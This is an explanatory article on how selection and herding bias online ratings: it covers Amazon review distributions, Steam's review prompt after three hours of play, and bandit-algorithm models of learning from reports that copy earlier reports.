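A bar chart of the star ratings on a site such as Amazon tends to look like the letter J, with a short bar at one star, a dip in the middle and a tall bar at five. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, found this shape in about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos, collected in 2005. Depending on the category, 72% to 78% of the reviews gave four or five stars. Products that averaged three stars also had peaks at both ends, so a middling average usually meant reviewers disagreed.

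Hu and colleagues propose two causes. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so those who would have given a low rating rarely get the chance, which raises the average. Among buyers, people with strong opinions are more likely to write a review, whether to brag or to moan, which leaves fewer middling ratings and can push the average either way. In their mathematical model, the average rating equals the product's true quality only if the two effects cancel out.

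To see what ratings look like without this selection, they asked 66 students to listen to the music CD *Mr. A-Z* and rate it, and 60 did. The students gave it an average of 3.12 stars, compared with 3.54 on Amazon. Only 3% of the students gave it five stars and 7% gave it one, while on Amazon almost half of the ratings were five stars and 17% were one. The experiment covered only one CD and a small group of students, who may differ from the people who buy it. Because the students hadn't bought the CD and nearly all of them rated it, the experiment removed both causes at once and can't show how much each contributes.

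Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, provide better evidence on the decision whether to write a review. They compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that extreme ratings are common on most platforms but less common on those where each reviewer rates many products. In an experiment, people who had to review the last product they had used gave less extreme ratings than people who chose which product to review.

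Whether the first cause matters depends on who uses the average. Someone already thinking of buying the CD probably resembles the people who bought it, so the buyers' ratings may be a fair guide. A recommender that shows the CD to people who would never have looked for it has to predict what those people would think. Even a complete set of honest ratings may not help much if tastes differ. In the model from *Beyond the Stars* (2025), when two equally large groups want opposite things, average ratings reflect taste instead of quality and don't make customers better off.

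### Songs people chose and songs picked at random

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) measured selection directly on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could rate the song playing from 1 to 5, and their ratings influenced what the station played next. In 2006, volunteers also rated ten songs the researchers picked at random from a pool of 1,000. The main analysis covers the 5,400 volunteers who had already rated at least ten songs in normal use.

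Fours and fives were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs people had chosen to rate. The difference seems to come mainly from which songs people rate, rather than from volunteers being stricter in the survey. In about 1,700 cases, someone happened to get a song they had rated before, and the two ratings mostly agreed, though some people may have remembered their earlier answer.

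Marlin and colleagues asked listeners how often they rate songs they love, hate or feel neutral about. They also used 400 of the volunteers to estimate how likely a listener was to have rated a song, depending on the score they would give it. The table matches the five opinions to the five scores.

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that they have rated a given song |
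|---|---|---|
| Hate (1) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5) | 94% | 22.5% |

The middle column has the dip that the brag-or-moan explanation predicts. The last column has almost no peak at the low end, probably because a station that adapts to listeners' taste rarely plays songs they hate, so they have few chances to rate those songs.

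These chances are enough to produce a large error in the average rating. If a listener's opinions of 1,000 songs were spread evenly over the five scores, the true average would be 3.0. At the estimated rates, this listener would leave about 68 ratings, averaging 4.4.

The researchers then trained a program on about 218,000 ratings from normal use and had it predict the ratings of the random songs. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.21 points when it ignored selection and 0.71 when it used the estimated chances. Making the program more complex without accounting for selection improved its fit to the ordinary ratings but made its predictions for the random songs slightly worse. A company that tested the program only on ordinary ratings would have seen the improvement but not the worse predictions.

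The 41% reduction in error is a best case because it relies on chances estimated from random ratings, which most companies don't have. When the program adjusted those chances itself, it improved much less and tended to treat almost every missing rating as a two. Some of the gain may come from predicting lower scores for everything, which makes predictions more accurate without changing which songs come first.

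Recommenders can cause this selection themselves. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) reports that new MovieLens users first rate 15 films, and the site then uses those ratings to choose films for them. Average ratings jumped at the 16th film and then gradually declined. Pan and colleagues suggest that the site recommends the films with the highest predicted ratings first. If the site also began to display those predictions at the 16th film, anchoring could account for part of the jump.

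### When readers can correct for selection

A reader who knows how reviewers are selected can still learn about quality from their reviews. Suppose 90% of a good restaurant's reviews are positive and 70% of a bad one's are, because only people who like that kind of food go to either. Someone who knows this and sees 71% after thousands of reviews can conclude that the restaurant is bad, even though most of its reviews are positive. But if only devoted fans go, and they praise whatever they get, both restaurants get the same reviews, and more reviews won't help the reader tell them apart.

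Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) study this problem mathematically in *Learning From Reviews*. Each customer in the model looks at earlier reviews, decides whether to buy, and may leave a review. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) cite this work in *Ask More, Hear Less* and attribute the difficulty to the influence of earlier reviews on who buys and reviews next. High ratings can attract customers who are less keen on that sort of product, and their lower ratings then pull down the average even though the product hasn't changed.

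Acemoglu and colleagues give conditions under which customers still learn a product's true quality, both when they see every past review and when they see only a summary. Customers must remain able to tell good products from bad ones by their reviews after accounting for who was likely to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that giving customers more information doesn't always make them learn faster.

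The result depends on customers knowing how tastes vary and being able to calculate what each review implies. A recommender that just averages the stars makes no such correction. The correction is also hard in practice. In the Yahoo study, the program did well with good estimates of who rates what, but much worse when it had to work them out from the ratings.

### Asking customers to rate

A platform can also try to get ratings from people who would otherwise stay silent. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2020) found that requests for reviews bring in customers with moderate experiences and make reviews more representative. Making it easier to rate may have a similar effect. In 2019, Amazon began letting customers leave a star rating without writing a review. Mahlendorf, Hegers and Wu followed 500,000 products through the change,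 according to ResponseSource's *Removing written reviews increases usefulness and authenticity of product star ratings*. After a year, the products had more than three times as many ratings as written reviews, and their average rating had risen from 4.17 to 4.32 stars. The ratings also agreed more closely with independent product tests. Apparently, the writing requirement had put off satisfied customers more than dissatisfied ones, so the higher average was more accurate.

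*Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* (Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse, 2017) compared reviews that four online retailers had requested by email with reviews that customers wrote unprompted. Requested ratings were up to half a star higher and stayed steady over time, while unprompted ones drifted down. The emails reached a new group of reviewers and let people rate without first seeing what others had said. The requested ratings showed no sign of herding. The gap could therefore reflect who answered, what they saw before answering, or both.

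Requests may also discourage people who would have written anyway. In 2012, TripAdvisor started a programme that let hotels collect reviews from their guests and publish them, labelled as requested by the hotel. In *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the hotels that joined, using more than 700,000 reviews from TripAdvisor and Expedia (Wang, 2026). The total number of reviews rose by 34.3% and the average rating by 0.151 stars. Reviews became less specific and 16.9% shorter, and the number of unprompted reviews fell by 15.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this fall largely to a loss of motivation among people who would otherwise have volunteered.

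These figures fit the half-star gap at the retailers well. For every 100 reviews a hotel would have had without requests, it had about 134, roughly 84 unprompted and 50 requested. If the unprompted reviews kept the same average, the requested ones must have averaged about 0.4 stars higher to raise the overall average by 0.151.

Hotels chose whether to join, so those that did may have been improving anyway. The comparison with Expedia helps, because a hotel that improved should have gained on both sites. But if hotels could choose which guests to ask, they had a reason to ask the happy ones. HKUST Business Review reports that ratings rose most among smaller, cheaper and less popular hotels, so requests can also change how hotels rank against each other.

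Even if a platform gets a representative group of customers to post ratings, its average can still be biased, because those customers may not rate honestly. *The platform matters* compares customers' posted reviews with their survey answers. On TripAdvisor, the people who posted were fairly representative, but those who had given negative answers in the survey tended to post more positive ratings.

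More reviews don't necessarily lead to better choices either. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* also describes an experiment that offered guests incentives to review Airbnb listings with no reviews yet. According to *Airbnb study sheds light on whether incentivizing customer reviews makes a difference* (2023), the incentivised reviews didn't improve later transactions, and by some measures guests and listings were matched less well.

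### Steam's prompt after three hours of play

Chen and colleagues' own study covers a much larger change. Steam is a leading online shop for PC games, where players review a game by recommending it or not. On October 30, 2019, its owner, Valve, began asking players to review games they had recently played. Reviews rose from about 17,000 a day to about 70,000.

Valve doesn't say when the question appears, but every review shows how long its author had played. From 21.6 million reviews of 315 popular games, Chen and colleagues inferred that it appears at 180 minutes. After the launch, 2,316 reviews came from players at 179 minutes and 11,163 from players at 180 minutes. Before the launch, the two numbers were almost equal. The biggest jump was at 180 minutes in each of 40 random halves of the games, so the inference is convincing. There are smaller jumps at 10 and 30 hours.

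People who have played for three hours and one minute should be much like those who have played for two hours and 59 minutes. Any small difference that already existed at the three-hour mark should show up before the launch as well, so the researchers subtract it:

effect of the prompt = jump at three hours after launch − jump at three hours before launch

For the share of positive reviews, this gives 7.4 − 0.8 = 6.6 percentage points. After the launch, the half hour just above the mark had 4.25 times as many reviews as the half hour just below it, compared with 0.97 times before.

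From these jumps, Chen and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the added reviews were positive, compared with 86% of reviews from players just below the three-hour mark. Players just above the mark also wrote shorter reviews and were more likely to keep playing. The prompt appeared only after three hours of play, so anyone who gave up on a game after one hour never saw it.

Despite the extra praise, the ranking of games changed little at first. With 50 reviews per game, the correlation between players' and critics' scores went from 0.42 to 0.41. With 200 reviews per game, the correlation had fallen from 0.42 to 0.35 by 2021–22, but the games may have changed by then, and critics rarely update their scores.

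### How scores react when opinion changes

Players also use ratings to check whether a game has got worse, perhaps after a bad update. Chen and colleagues tested this using the share of positive reviews from people in their first two hours, before the prompt. Their term "pass-through" means the fraction of a month's change in this share that also appears in another group's reviews. At a pass-through of 0.73, a 10-point fall among the newest players goes with a 7.3-point fall in the other group.

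The table compares players just below and just above the prompt.

| Measure | 2–3 hours, before launch | 2–3 hours, after | 3–4 hours, before launch | 3–4 hours, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through, in percentage points | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Pass-through, in log odds | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with the newest players, all reviews | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with the newest players, 20 reviews per group | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
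| Downturns in which the score drops to a lower label | 47% | 41% | 42% | 12% |

The sharp fall in the first row has two causes, which contribute about equally. One is arithmetic. Let R be the share of positive reviews, and let the log odds be the logarithm of the number of positive reviews divided by the number of negative ones. For small changes:

change in R = R × (1 − R) × change in log odds

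R × (1 − R) is 0.16 at 80% positive and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same small shift in opinion moves the higher score less than a third as far. With a larger shift, such as complaints doubling relative to praise, a game at 80% falls to 67%, while one at 95% falls only to about 90%.

Measuring pass-through in log odds removes this effect, but pass-through still fell above the mark and hardly changed below it. The positive share also seems to fall less among the added reviews when a game is doing badly. In each game's worst months, 81% of reviews just below the mark were positive, compared with 88% in other months. Among the added reviews, 96% were positive, compared with 97%. In log odds, the drop among the added reviews was about half as large, though the 95% interval runs from about a fifth as large to equally large. One plausible reason is that people who volunteer a review often do so because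 something has changed, while people who answer a prompt say whether they like the game in general. The most annoyed players may also have left before the prompt appeared.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

A score that moves less can still be informative. To separate how much a score moves from how informative it is, Chen and colleagues borrow two ideas from signal detection theory, which describes how people or instruments pick out real events from noise. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes real events from noise, and the criterion is how much evidence it takes to trigger a response. If two doctors are equally good at reading scans but one reports a problem only when it is very clear, that doctor will raise fewer false alarms and miss more cases.

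The reviews' sensitivity depends on how well they follow the newest players' opinions. Using all the reviews, their correlation with those opinions fell by 0.03 more above the mark than below it, with an interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. With 20 reviews from each group, the extra fall was 0.09. Readers therefore learn less about changes from each review above the mark than before, but there are so many more of these reviews that the total information may have barely changed. A larger loss is still possible, because the interval includes an extra fall of 0.13, which is about a third of the correlation before the launch.

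The criterion depends on Steam's labels, such as "Very Positive", which change when the score crosses 95%, 80%, 70%, 40% or 20%. Valve kept these boundaries while scores rose and fluctuated less. Chen and colleagues applied them to each group's score and counted how often the label dropped in months when opinion among the newest players fell by at least ten points. For the group above the mark, the label dropped in 42% of such months before the launch and 12% after, though there were only 72 such months before and 32 after. Relative to the group below, the share fell by 23 percentage points, with an interval from a 50-point fall to a 3-point rise.

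In a reconstruction of the score that shoppers see, the label fell in 38% of downturns before the launch and 9% after. False alarms also fell, from 10% of calm months to 3%. No other rule that the researchers tried clearly caught more downturns with equally few false alarms. Valve could make the labels more responsive, but they would then also produce more false alarms.

The newest players' ratings can miss a decline in a game's quality. Chen and colleagues also looked at problems that developers had admitted to, such as outages and lost progress. The newest players' ratings didn't fall at those times, but the score over all reviews fell by 1.0 point for problems before the launch and 2.9 points for those after it. These problems mainly led to more complaints, and the prompt had increased complaints far less than praise. The comparison is rough because there were only 25 usable cases after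 the launch, but it suggests that Steam's score can still reflect an obvious failure.

### What the Steam data leave open

The data don't mark which reviews were prompted, so the researchers had to infer the added reviews by subtraction. The prompt changed both who reviewed and how many did. Comparing equal numbers of reviews helps separate the two, but it can't show whether the same player would answer differently when asked. The prompt also let people review without visiting the shop page, where they would have seen the current score. Chen and colleagues found little sign that this mattered, though they couldn't see what each reviewer had looked at. The detailed data end in January 2021, so most of the period they cover after the launch falls in the pandemic.

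An experiment could help show whether prompts change who reviews a game or how they rate it. It would prompt a random half of players to post a review and privately survey everyone about how much they enjoyed the game. If the prompted half posted more favorable reviews, but individual players' reviews matched their survey answers equally well in both halves, the difference would come from who chose to review. The experiment should include people who stopped playing early. The Epic Games Store already chooses at random whom to ask, but only among people who have played for more than two hours.

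A recommender that treats prompted and unprompted reviews alike may favour games that keep people playing long enough to see the three-hour review prompt. Chen and colleagues estimate that the prompt multiplied the ratio of positive to negative reviews by about 2.3 for the average game. If that applied to the whole score, a long game that would have had 80% positive reviews would show about 90%. A game that takes two hours to finish never triggers the prompt, so one with 85% would stay at 85% and rank below the long game. Valve presumably knows which reviews followed a prompt, and could compare the two games using only the unprompted ones.

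## Theory: can an algorithm learn when reports copy earlier reports?

Valve could set prompted reviews aside, but no platform can do that with herded ratings, because almost everyone who rates an item could have seen the earlier ratings. Tang and Ho asked whether a bandit algorithm can still find the best item when it sees only reports that depend on earlier ones. They still measured regret by users' experiences. The algorithm can learn if a record of 1,000 reports influences people no more than a record of ten, but no algorithm can if the influence keeps growing until it overwhelms people's own experience.

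### Reports that follow the average

In the first model, the chance of a positive report is F(θ, ρ). Here θ is the item's quality (the chance of a good experience) and ρ is the share of its reports so far that are positive. F rises with θ and never falls as ρ rises. The simplest example is a weighted average:

F(θ, ρ) = w1 × θ + w2 × ρ, with w1 + w2 = 1

Suppose both weights are 0.5, the quality is 0.7, and only 40% of the reports so far are positive. The next report is then positive with a chance of 0.55. That is above 0.4, so the average will tend to rise. In general, after n reports:

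expected change in the average = (F(θ, ρ) − ρ) / (n + 1)

Tang and Ho point out that this is the formula for gradient descent, a standard way to find the lowest point of a curve by repeatedly stepping downhill. Here the curve's slope is ρ − F(θ, ρ), and each report moves the average one step. Any single step can go the wrong way by chance, but the expected step is always downhill. The steps shrink because a new report changes an average of 1,000 reports much less than an average of ten. They shrink slowly enough for the average to reach the bottom from any starting point, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but fast enough for the noise to die out, since the sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is finite.

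At the bottom of the curve, F(θ, ρ) = ρ, so new reports have the same average as the old ones. If the slope of F with respect to ρ is below one, there is only one such point. When ρ rises by 0.1, F rises by less than 0.1, so the two can't be equal again. The average therefore settles at that point whatever the first reports are.

With the weighted average, that point is ρ = θ, so the average eventually reaches the item's true quality, though this can take a very long time. Each new report reduces the expected gap between the average and θ by a fraction w1 / (n + 1). Compounded over t reports, these reductions make the first report's influence fade roughly as t to the power −w1. In the table, which is calculated from the model, influence means how far the expected average would move if the first report had been positive instead of negative, starting from 100% when it is the only report.

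| Weight on own experience (w1) | Influence left after 100 reports | Influence left after 10,000 reports | Reports needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest reports) | 1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.65 | 5.6% | 0.3% | about 40 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.1% | about 130 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 17% | about 143,000 |

In the second row, which matches the 35% pull in the joke experiments, the first report soon stops mattering. It matters for much longer in the last row, where w1 is 0.2. If an item of quality 0.7 happens to get a negative first report and one of quality 0.5 a positive one, the better item's expected average after 100 reports is 0.40 and the worse item's is 0.71. After 10,000 reports each, the worse item is still very slightly ahead.

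Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, examine speeding this up by giving recent ratings more weight in the average the platform displays, so that early ratings lose influence sooner. If each report's weight is proportional to its position in the sequence, the tenfold reduction in the last row takes about 730 reports instead of 143,000. But the average then relies on fewer ratings and is noisier, so without herding this weighting only slows learning. Xie and colleagues also prove that the effect of a limited number of fake ratings eventually disappears, as long as herding doesn't become total.

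### An algorithm for the first model

Tang and Ho adapt the upper-confidence-bound method, one of the four in the comics experiment, in two ways. First, the algorithm estimates an item's quality as the θ for which F(θ, ρ) equals the current average ρ, rather than as ρ itself. Second, the bonus for rarely tried items shrinks more slowly when herding is strong, because the average is then less reliable. Halving the bonus takes four times as many reports when reports are honest, and 32 times as many when w1 is 0.2.

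They prove that this algorithm has sublinear regret whenever the slope of F in ρ stays below one. If the slope is at most a half, the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor, as it does with honest reports. With stronger herding, the bound quickly gets worse for items that are close in quality. It is proportional to 1 divided by the gap between the items for honest reports, but to 1 divided by the fourth power of the gap when w1 is 0.2.

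Much of this cost seems avoidable, because the algorithm uses only the current average and ignores what the average was when each user reported. Under the weighted-average model, a platform that knows the weights can correct each report separately:

corrected report = (report − w2 × average at the time) / w1

The corrected reports average θ from the start, so a bad first report does no lasting damage. They are noisier than honest reports because the correction divides by w1. With w1 at 0.2, the platform needs up to about 25 times as many reports as it would with honest ones, but this is still far better than waiting for 143,000 reports to dilute the first.

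Both methods assume that the platform knows F, which Tang and Ho suggest it could learn through market research or behavioural experiments that compare people's experiences with their reports. They say that small errors in F do little harm.

### When the average settles in the wrong place

The average ends up at the true quality in the weighted-average example because everyone herds equally. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, let the weight that people give to the displayed average vary from person to person. They find that the average still settles at the truth if this weight is unrelated to people's own opinions. Otherwise it settles at:

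final average = true average − (covariance of weight and own opinion) / (1 − average weight)

Suppose half of a film's viewers enjoy it. Viewers who enjoy it give the displayed average a weight of 0.2, while the others give it 0.6, perhaps because criticising feels more awkward than praising. The formula then gives a final average of 0.67 instead of 0.5. A second film that 60% of viewers enjoy, and whose viewers all herd equally, would settle at 0.6 and rank below the first.

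This is consistent with Tang and Ho's result, since their algorithm would convert the 0.67 back to 0.5 if it were given F. Even without knowing F, a platform would eventually rank the items correctly by their averages if F were the same for all of them, because a higher θ always leads to a higher final average. The ranking goes wrong when people herd differently on different items, which seems likely because, for example, a cult horror film and a children's film have different viewers.

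The average can also have several resting points if the slope of F is greater than one somewhere. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025), a review of urn models, includes an extreme case in which each newcomer checks three earlier choices at random and copies the majority. If 60% of earlier choices were for one option, the next person chooses it with a chance of about 65%, so its share climbs towards 100%. Likewise, a share below half falls towards zero. Kontalexi and colleagues show that ratings can also have more than one resting point when opinions are polarised and people defer more to the average the further it is from their own view. In their simulations, the same 10,000 people produced one of two very different averages depending on the order in which they rated. If people defer less as the gap widens, there is only one resting point.

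Tang and Ho note that an algorithm that knows F could still infer the quality from the value the average settles at. But they have no general result on how fast the average settles in this case, so they can't guarantee sublinear regret.

### Reports that follow an ever longer record

In the first model, an average of three reports influences people as much as an average of 3,000. Tang and Ho's second model drops this assumption. Users treat earlier reports as evidence about the item and count their own experience as if it were m further reports:

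chance of a positive report = (mθ + nρ) / (m + n)

Here n is again the number of earlier reports. When m is 2, a user's own experience makes up 20% of the total after eight reports, 2% after 98 and 0.2% after 998. Xie and colleagues' proof that the average converges to the truth requires the weight on earlier ratings to stay below a limit that is less than 100%, but in this model that weight approaches 100% as reports accumulate.

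The formula describes a Pólya urn. The urn starts with mθ red balls, which stand for positive reports, and m(1 − θ) blue ones, where fractions of a ball are allowed. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After n draws the urn holds mθ + nρ red balls out of m + n, so the next ball is red with the probability given by the formula.

The share of red balls always settles at some value, but that value is random because early draws change the odds for later ones. More draws therefore don't average out the luck of the first few. Tang and Ho show that the final average is a random draw from a Beta distribution with parameters mθ and m(1 − θ). Its mean is θ, and its variance is θ(1 − θ) / (m + 1), which doesn't shrink as more reports arrive.

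Suppose m = 2 and two items have qualities of 0.7 and 0.5. The worse item's final average then follows a Beta(1, 1) distribution, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the better item's final average is x, the worse item finishes ahead with probability 1 − x. The expected value of x is 0.7, so the overall probability that the worse item finishes ahead is 0.3. An algorithm that settled on the item with the higher average would choose wrongly in 30% of such cases and lose 0.2 in every round from then on, however many ratings arrived. The risk is smaller when people trust their own experience more, falling to about 9% at m = 20.

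### Why no algorithm can succeed in the second model

To correct each report separately, as in the first model, an algorithm would have to undo the herding by multiplying the report by (m + n) / m. When m is 2, it would multiply the thousandth report and all the noise in it by about 500.

Tang and Ho prove that no other method works either. They use Fisher information, which measures how much an observation helps to estimate an unknown quantity, in this case θ. Each new report depends less on θ than the one before, so its information falls roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the square of the number of reports. Even infinitely many reports therefore provide only a finite amount of information. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than 1 divided by that total, so some uncertainty about θ always remains. To achieve sublinear regret, an algorithm would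 have to show the best item almost all the time in the long run, which would require distinguishing it from the next best with near certainty.

The total information a platform can ever get from an item's reports can be very small. For m = 2 and a quality of 0.5, it equals the information in about 3.3 honest reports. The first report, which is honest because there is nothing to copy, supplies 30% of that total.

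Franchini mentions that an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, as in this example, behaves exactly like a coin whose chance of heads was picked at random between 0 and 1 before the first toss. Someone who watched the coin forever would learn that chance exactly, but nothing about what else it could have been. Similarly, endless reports reveal an item's final average, which is a single noisy clue to its quality.

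A bias that grows with an item's history isn't always this harmful. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies hiring committees that favour people like those already hired. In its model, the average report on a group is the group's true value multiplied by a factor that rises with its share of past choices. The usual upper-confidence-bound algorithm has linear regret, for the same reason that the worse item stayed on top in the first section's example of reports that improve with each showing. But an algorithm that chooses all the remaining groups equally often, and drops one only when it falls clearly behind, has regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. It doesn't need to know the factor, because groups with nearly equal shares have nearly equal factors.

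Learning requires the same rule to apply to every option, and it gets harder as the number of options grows. If the factor that scales the gap equals an option's share, ten options with equal shares each have a factor of 0.1, so a true gap of 0.1 shows up as 0.01.

This works because the bias depends on how often the algorithm chooses each option, which the algorithm controls. In Tang and Ho's second model, showing two items equally often gives their users' own experiences equal weight, but one item may still have received better early reports by chance.

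### Hiding the record from some users

The impossibility result assumes that every user sees the earlier reports. Tang and Ho propose hiding them from the first users while a standard bandit algorithm learns from what those users report. The platform then shows everyone else the item that the algorithm showed most often, along with that item's earlier reports. With T users in total, hiding the reports from the first T^α users, for some α below 1, is enough to get sublinear regret. If α is one half, that is 1,000 users out of a million.

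Far fewer reports are enough to rank the items of quality 0.7 and 0.5. With 100 honest reports on each, the better item comes out ahead more than 99% of the time. But separating items of quality 0.70 and 0.69 by two standard errors takes about 17,000 reports on each, and a catalogue may contain thousands of items.

Tang and Ho call this a toy example, and it assumes that people report honestly when they can't see the record. Hiding the record removes herding, but a user who gives everyone five stars out of kindness will still do so. The platform also stops learning once it has made its choice, so it wouldn't notice if the item later got worse. Always hiding the record from a small random share of users would avoid that problem and also give every new item some reports that earlier ones haven't influenced.

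### Separating taste from herding

So far, each item has had a single quality for everybody. A contextual bandit also takes into account the traits of the items, so that it can learn what a particular user likes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects*, add herding to this kind of model:

rating = herding weight × item's past rating + (1 − herding weight) × user's own preference + noise

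The user's own preference is the match between the user's tastes and the item's traits, as in matrix factorisation. The algorithm is given the item's past rating and traits, but has to learn the user's tastes and the herding weight.

An algorithm can separate a user's taste from the influence of earlier ratings by treating the past rating as one more trait. Suppose Joe rates two films with the same traits, one with a past rating of 4.5 and the other with 2.5, and his ratings have no noise. He gives 3.7 to the first and 3.0 to the second. His taste can't explain the difference, so the herding weight, which is how much the past rating counts in his own, must be 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. Removing its effect gives a preference of about 3.3 for both films. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, TS-Conf, does this for many films at once with Thompson sampling. It draws plausible values for the tastes and the herding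 weight, but picks the film by taste alone.

The regret guarantee for TS-Conf gets worse by a factor of 1 / (1 − herding weight), which is about 1.5 at a weight of 0.35 and 5 at 0.8. The guarantee is sublinear only if the algorithm can learn the herding weight; otherwise, regret can be linear.

Learning the weight is harder than the example with Joe suggests, because real films differ in ways that a list of traits doesn't capture. A film may have a past rating of 4.5 because it is well acted. Joe likes good acting too, so he rates it higher than its traits predict. The algorithm attributes this to herding and underrates the film. Varying the displayed rating at random would fix the problem, because the random variation would be unrelated to the acting.

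Xu and colleagues tested TS-Conf on simulated feedback. They estimated tastes, traits and herding weights from MovieLens, Yelp, Amazon Music and Google Maps data, then generated the feedback from their own formula. TS-Conf had the lowest regret over 50,000 rounds, while the regret of ordinary algorithms kept growing linearly. The tests show that the algorithm works if people behave as the formula assumes, but they don't show whether people behave that way.

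The standard test has ten items with ten traits each, so the algorithm has to learn eleven numbers, a taste for each trait and a herding weight, from only ten items. The past rating also appears to be a fixed average from the dataset. If it is, the ratings alone couldn't separate herding from taste, and the result would depend partly on the algorithm's starting assumptions.

### Which model is closer to real ratings

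The joke experiments support the first model in one respect, because ratings moved roughly in proportion to the displayed number. But they don't distinguish the two models, because they didn't vary how many ratings the number was supposed to represent. The experiment with random up-votes doesn't distinguish them either, since it added a single vote to each comment.

Xie and colleagues estimated the herding weight from 284 Amazon products and 111 TripAdvisor hotels with at least 2,000 ratings each. It averaged 0.366 on Amazon and 0.416 on TripAdvisor, close to the figure of 0.35 for jokes. If these estimates are right and the first model holds, the first rating's influence falls to a tenth within about 45 ratings on Amazon and 65 on TripAdvisor, and Tang and Ho's algorithm would learn at close to the usual rate.

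But the estimates come from the order of the ratings alone. When a poor hotel improves, its later ratings drift away from its early average, just as they would if guests had at first copied a few unlucky early ratings. The method also assumes that the weight is constant, so it can't show whether the weight grows with the number of ratings. It would also miss the second kind of herding, because reports from a Pólya urn look exactly like honest reports on an item whose quality equals the final average. No analysis of one item's ratings can tell the two apart.

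A change in the item itself would reveal the difference. In the second model with m = 2, a game with 10,000 reviews would keep getting nearly the same share of positive reviews even after a disastrous update. On Steam, the share of positive reviews did change from month to month, and it tended to rise and fall together across different groups of players, even though many of the games had tens of thousands of reviews. So either m is much larger than 2 or many players review games without regard to the score.

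If m is large, the impossibility result matters much less. Suppose the 35% pull came from an average that people took to represent 1,000 ratings. Then m would be about 1,860, and the final average of an item of quality 0.7 would have a standard deviation of only 0.01. An algorithm would still put items of quality 0.70 and 0.69 in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, and its regret would still grow linearly, but each mistake would add only 0.01 to it per round.

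Both models may also be wrong to assume that a higher average never makes a positive report less likely. Kontalexi and colleagues cite studies of online ratings in which a higher average sometimes seems to have that effect, perhaps because people exaggerate to pull the average towards their own view. Xie and colleagues compared their herding model with an earlier one that also lets ratings move away from the average. The earlier model predicted new ratings better on TripAdvisor and Google's local reviews, and worse on Amazon and Yelp. Franchini reports that in experiments on choices between two options, the measured response to popularity varies with the options and with what people see, and no single curve fits all the experiments.

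A fairly simple experiment could test the main difference between Tang and Ho's models. All users would see the same average, say 4.5 stars, but a random half would be told that it comes from ten ratings and the rest that it comes from 10,000. In the first model, both groups move equally far towards 4.5. In the second, with m at 2, the ten-rating group moves 83% of the way and the 10,000-rating group practically all of it. If users did move further when told the larger number, the platform could weaken herding by not displaying how many ratings an item has.

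## Theory: payments, familiarity, distorted scales and biased comparisons

Users' reports can also be biased by things other than earlier ratings. A customer may rate a product more highly because the shop paid them to try it, or because they are used to products of that kind. Whether an algorithm can still learn depends mainly on whether the bias fades or, if it doesn't, follows a pattern the algorithm can use.

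### Paying users to explore

A shop can't force its customers to try other products instead of always buying the one with the highest average rating. It can offer a discount on another product, but customers who get the discount may rate that product more favourably. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the one behind the comics experiment) models this problem. The paper calls the effect "reward drift", but "payment-induced inflation" is a clearer name because the product doesn't change.

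In their model, a bandit algorithm recommends a product to each customer. If another product has a higher average, the shop pays the customer the difference:

payment = average of the leading product − average of the recommended product

The customer's report is the true reward plus some inflation. The inflation is zero without a payment, never falls as the payment rises, and is at most a constant l times the payment. The shop sees only the report. Even so, regret and the shop's total payments both grow only with log T, where T is the number of customers.

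This works because the payments shrink. In the upper-confidence-bound method, the bonus for a product with n ratings after t customers is √(2 log t / n). A product that trails the leader gets recommended only if its bonus makes up the difference in averages, so the payment can't exceed the bonus. Adding up the inflation in all n reports and dividing by n gives:

average inflation ≤ 2l × √(2 log t / n)

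The bias therefore shrinks as fast as the random error does. Liu and colleagues prove a bound under which the algorithm needs (l + 1)² times as many reports to rule out a worse product, or four times as many if l is 1. That number still grows only with log T. The shop sometimes has to pay people to try the best product too, but only while that product has no more ratings than the leader.

Liu and colleagues proved similar results for epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. They also ran simulations with nine products worth between 0.1 and 0.9. Customers who always chose the current leader lost nearly 6,000 in 20,000 rounds. The table shows how the three algorithms did with honest reports and with reports inflated by 1.1 times the payment.

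| Algorithm | Regret, honest | Regret, inflated | Payments, honest | Payments, inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | about 350 | 854 | 277 | 423 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 160 | 317 | 186 | 115 |
| Thompson sampling | 25 | 75 | 19 | 25 |

Inflation doubles or triples the regret, but paying customers to explore is still far better than leaving them to follow the leader.

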